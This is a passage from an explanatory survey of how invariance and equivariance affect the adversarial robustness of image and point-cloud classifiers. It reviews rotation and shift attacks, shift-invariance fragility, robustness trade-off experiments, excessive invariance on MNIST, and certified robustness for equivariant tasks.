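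Engstrom and colleagues did better by drawing ten transformed copies of each training example and training only on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long, and accuracy against the full search rose to 69.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 52.8 percent on ImageNet. Also taking a vote among the network's predictions for several random transformations of each test image raised the best results to 82 and 56 percent.

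Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the method used. A common method follows the gradient, changing the angle and shift step by step to raise the loss. This left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7 percent accuracy, while the full search cut it to 2.8 percent, so a developer who had tried only the gradient method would have thought the network fairly robust. The loss has many separate peaks as the angle changes, and the gradient method gets stuck on low ones.

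Large models trained on far more data were also sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shifted photographs by one pixel and checked whether a model still matched each one to the same stored image. DINOv2, the most accurate model in the comparison, kept the same match for less than 85 percent of random shifts, and for less than 63 percent of images when an attacker chose the shift. A different match doesn't always mean a different label, so wrong labels are probably less common than these figures suggest. The figures also predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Those models may be more consistent, since larger models and more data reduced equivariance error in tests by Gruver and colleagues, but high accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show that they are.

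The same comparison included a network with guaranteed invariance to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. The guarantee doesn't cover camera movement, which brings new scenery into the image, and this network was also far from robust to realistic one-pixel shifts.

Built-in rotational symmetry has a similar limit. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks resisted geometric attacks significantly better than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the improvement was large for small rotations and shifts but marginal for local distortions, which stretch parts of an image. A network built for quarter turns has no exact guarantee against the rotations that Engstrom and colleagues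 used, because none exceeded 30 degrees. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) obtained a guarantee for point clouds by canonicalisation, but not for photographs, because rotating a pixel grid blurs the image.

### One attack in every orientation

Attackers can also change individual pixels by amounts too small to notice. Let f be an exactly invariant classifier, and suppose that adding a small change d to the image x changes its label. Then for every symmetry g,

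f(g(x + d)) = f(x + d) ≠ f(x) = f(gx)

g(x + d) = gx + gd, and gd is the same size as d

so gd fools the classifier on the turned image gx. (The second line holds for quarter turns and reflections, which only move pixels around.) An attacker who finds one successful change therefore has one for every orientation. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, conclude that the best possible attack on an invariant classifier succeeds equally often on original and transformed images.

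A change to an image that fools an ordinary network may stop working when the image is rotated or reflected. This gives little protection, because the attacker can look for a new change in each orientation. An attacker who can choose the orientation has eight chances to find a weak spot, one for each symmetry of a square. An invariant classifier gives the same output for all eight orientations, so choosing among them doesn't help the attacker.

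Invariance thus spreads the network's weaknesses evenly but does not determine how many there are. The argument that it also reduces their number is that an equivariant network can learn only a smaller set of functions. An ordinary network might recognise ships partly by faint horizontal stripes that are common by chance in the training photographs, and an attacker could add such stripes to a picture of a lorry. A rotation-invariant network would have to treat stripes in every direction alike, and these are less likely to single out ships.

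Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, make this argument and support it with a theorem about the margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen class and a rival. The smallest change that can fool a classifier is at least the margin divided by the steepest slope of the margin nearby. They prove that, for an equivariant network, this slope is equally steep at an image x and its transformed copy gx, but it could be very steep at both. They also argue that the output is less sensitive to changes that move an image along its orbit, the set of its transformed copies. For a network built for quarter turns, the orbit is only four separate images, so no small change can move an image along it. This part of the argument therefore doesn't show that such a network resists small pixel changes.

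### When invariance makes a network fragile

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, gave a simple case where invariance makes an attack much easier. A classifier has to tell a white dot from a black dot on a grey background. The image has d pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

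If the dot is always in the same place, a linear classifier can look at that pixel alone, and the attacker has to change it by 1. If the dot can be anywhere, a linear classifier can only add up all the pixels. The white-dot image has a total of 1, so darkening every pixel by 1/d brings it to the boundary between the classes. The size of that attack is

√(d · (1/d)²) = 1/√d

In a 32 by 32 pixel image this is 1/32, and each pixel changes by less than a thousandth. Singla and colleagues prove that a simple kind of infinitely wide, shift-invariant convolutional network learns this fragile rule. The real convolutional networks they trained on the two images were about as fragile.

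However, a shift-invariant classifier can use a more robust rule. It could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and output "white" if the sum is positive. This rule also ignores the dot's position, but fooling it takes an attack of size 0.71 at any image size. No classifier that handles every position can guarantee more for both colours, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only √2 (about 1.41) apart. Invariance by itself therefore lowers the attainable robustness from 1 to 0.71, and the rest of the loss comes from the rule the network learns.

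On real images, Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks resisted small changes better than shift-invariant convolutional ones on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Making a convolutional network less shift-invariant also made it more robust, which is better evidence because the networks compared have fewer other differences. Their comparison of large classifiers also suggests that shift invariance reduces robustness, but those networks differ in many other ways.

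### Training for rotations and for pixel changes

Kamath and colleagues tested the trade-off by training networks on randomly rotated images, varying the range of rotation from none to the full circle. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts every pixel to raise the loss while keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. As the range of training rotations widened, predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under attack. This happened in both ordinary convolutional networks and networks with group convolutions.

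The experiment mainly shows the effect of augmentation. A network with built-in quarter-turn symmetry learns nothing from quarter-turned copies, so the other angles must have caused its decline. Recognising objects at every angle is a harder task, and a network of the same size may have less capacity left to make its decisions robust.

The next table gives results for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The rotations could be by any angle, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

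| Training | Unchanged images | Random rotation | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD attacks | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| PGD attacks on rotated images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training for robustness to rotations gave almost no robustness to PGD attacks, and vice versa. Adding rotations to the training against PGD lowered accuracy under attack from 44.9 to 32.8 percent, but accuracy on unchanged images fell just as sharply. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 56 percent were still classified correctly under attack by the network trained only against PGD, and 60 percent by the network also trained on rotations. Adding rotations therefore made the network worse at recognising objects, but no more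 fragile when it got them right. Gradually raising the difficulty of both tasks recovered some of the loss on every measure.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial dataset. One number in each input matches the label with probability p and stays reliable under both rotation and attack. Many other numbers are each weakly correlated with the label, and an attacker can reverse those correlations. Under their theorem, no classifier can exceed accuracy p on both rotated and attacked inputs. However, a classifier that uses only the reliable number can reach p on both, which is 90 percent if p is 0.9.

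Training against pixel changes can also make a network worse at handling rotations. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for rotations and shifts that would fool networks on MNIST, accuracy fell to 26.0 percent for an ordinary network and 1.2 percent for one trained to resist pixel changes.

### A newer test in favour of equivariance

Wang, Uddin and colleagues, by contrast, report that built-in symmetry made a network harder to attack. They trained a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, in which every convolutional layer is equivariant under quarter turns, without attacked images. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, it kept 65.0 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 67.0 percent for an ordinary network trained on PGD attacks. The figures were 52.4 and 54.0 percent at 0.03, and 37.8 and 42.1 percent at 0.05. At 0.10, the equivariant network's accuracy fell to 12.5 percent.

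If these figures hold up, the architecture protects the network nearly as well as training against attacks does, without requiring that training. The figures are surprising because an attack of 8/255, or about 0.03, reduced the accuracy of Kamath and colleagues' ordinary VGG16 to almost zero. A difference in scale could explain part of the gap, because many programs rescale pixel values before an attack, and the same number can then mean a smaller change in the picture.

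The equivariant network may also be less robust than its results against these attacks suggest. Wang, Uddin and colleagues used PGD and FGSM, its one-step version. Both follow the defended network's own gradients, so they are adapted to it in that limited sense, but gradients can mislead an attacker, as they did in the search for bad rotations. The team did not report attacks that work without gradients, or attacks made on an ordinary network and then tried on the equivariant one. Either could show whether the network is robust or merely hard for PGD to search. This doubt matters less for Kamath and colleagues' finding that some networks became easier to fool, because every successful attack proves a weakness.

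Another result from the same study makes symmetry a less likely explanation for the robustness. The researchers combined an ordinary branch with equivariant ones, so the networks as a whole were not equivariant. On clean photographs, the version with both rotation and scale branches resisted attacks best. On photographs already damaged by noise, blur or fog, an attack of size 0.01 reduced its average accuracy to 3.0 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for an ordinary network and 13.6 percent for the version with only a rotation branch. If symmetry were the main cause of the robustness, adding a second symmetry should not have reversed the benefit.

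### When the answer should change

A network can also fail by giving the same output when the right answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST to try to make people read them as different digits, while keeping each pixel within 0.4 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people judged the results. An automatic method changed the digit people saw in 37 of 100 images, and one of the researchers, altering images by hand, changed it in 44 of 50.

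They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87 percent of test images, no change within the 0.4 limit could alter its correct answer. The proof was right, but the network agreed with the human judges on only 63 percent of the automatically altered images and 12 percent of the handmade ones, because it kept giving the original label after the digit had become a different one.

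Other networks showed the same pattern. Some images were altered automatically, within a limit of 0.3, in ways that changed the label people gave them. An ordinary network matched the new human label on 33 percent of these images, while one trained with PGD to resist changes of that size matched it on none. Such training works on MNIST because the digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this dataset and is hard for an attacker to change, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

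A linear model shows why resisting small changes and responding to meaningful ones are separate problems. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that the most a matrix can stretch an input change is independent of the least it can stretch one. If a model multiplies its first input by 100 and its second by 0, its output is too sensitive to the first and doesn't depend on the second at all. Reducing the 100 doesn't make the output depend on the second input.

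In the MNIST experiments, the training objective caused the excessive invariance. A false built-in symmetry can also cause it, such as one that gives a 6 the same label after a half turn makes it a 9. A test based on the same symmetry would find no violation. True symmetries may reduce excessive invariance. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training against pixel changes, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though still less often than an ordinary network's did.

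### Guarantees for tasks with symmetry

For a task with symmetry, an ordinary definition of robustness asks for the wrong thing. If a molecule rotates and its atoms move slightly, the predicted forces should rotate too, not stay the same. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore turn the output back before comparing. A prediction f(x) is robust if

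distance( f(x), g⁻¹ f(gx′) ) ≤ δ

for every symmetry g and every x′ within a distance ε of x. With ε = 0, δ is a limit on the equivariance error. If the only symmetry is the one that does nothing, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness.

Checking directly that a network is robust to small changes combined with symmetries would require searching over both together. For an equivariant network f, any symmetry g and changed input x′ satisfy g⁻¹ f(gx′) = g⁻¹ g f(x′) = f(x′), so a guarantee against small changes alone also covers every orientation of the input. The same property lets an attacker reuse a change in every orientation.

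Schuchardt and colleagues obtained such proofs with randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs. The noisy copies of two similar inputs largely overlap, which limits how far the combined outputs can differ. The noise and the method of combining must both respect the symmetry, or the smoothed network may lose it. Because the procedure samples the noise, its guarantees hold only with high probability.

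PointNet and DGCNN, two classifiers that ignore the order of their input points, both kept over 80 percent accuracy on ModelNet40 after smoothing. DGCNN had much stronger robustness guarantees, although both have the same symmetry. These guarantees cover reordered points but not rotated shapes.

For molecules, the researchers used DimeNet++, an equivariant model of forces. The guaranteed limits on how much its predictions could change were on average 2 to 13 times smaller than its test errors. But these limits apply only to displacements of up to 2 femtometres, roughly the diameter of a proton. Atoms at room temperature vibrate over distances thousands of times larger, so the result shows that the method works but offers little practical protection.

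A guarantee of this kind holds against every attack within its limits, so it does not depend on how strong a tested attack was. It does not show that the original prediction was right, and it is harmful if the limits include changes that should alter the answer.

### What each remedy stops

Full test-time averaging, canonicalisation and equivariant architectures all stop an attacker from gaining anything by applying an exact symmetry to the input. Canonicalisation can introduce another weakness, however, because a tiny pixel change may alter which orientation it chooses. None of these methods removes errors that the network makes in every orientation, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones.

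| Remedy | Rotations and shifts | Small pixel changes | Changes that alter the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | Fewer successful attacks, no guarantee | Can make attacks easier | Some help when combined with training against pixel changes |
| Training on the worst of ten copies, with voting | Far fewer successful attacks, no guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Full averaging, canonicalisation or equivariant architecture | Stops exact symmetries in the chosen set; no guarantee for others | No guarantee; evidence conflicts | No guarantee; a false symmetry causes errors |
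| Training against pixel changes | Little help, sometimes harm | Fewer successful attacks, no guarantee | Can make errors more common |
| Equivariant network with symmetric smoothing | Stops exact symmetries in the chosen set | Stops all changes up to the proven limit, with high probability | No help; harmful if the limit is too wide |
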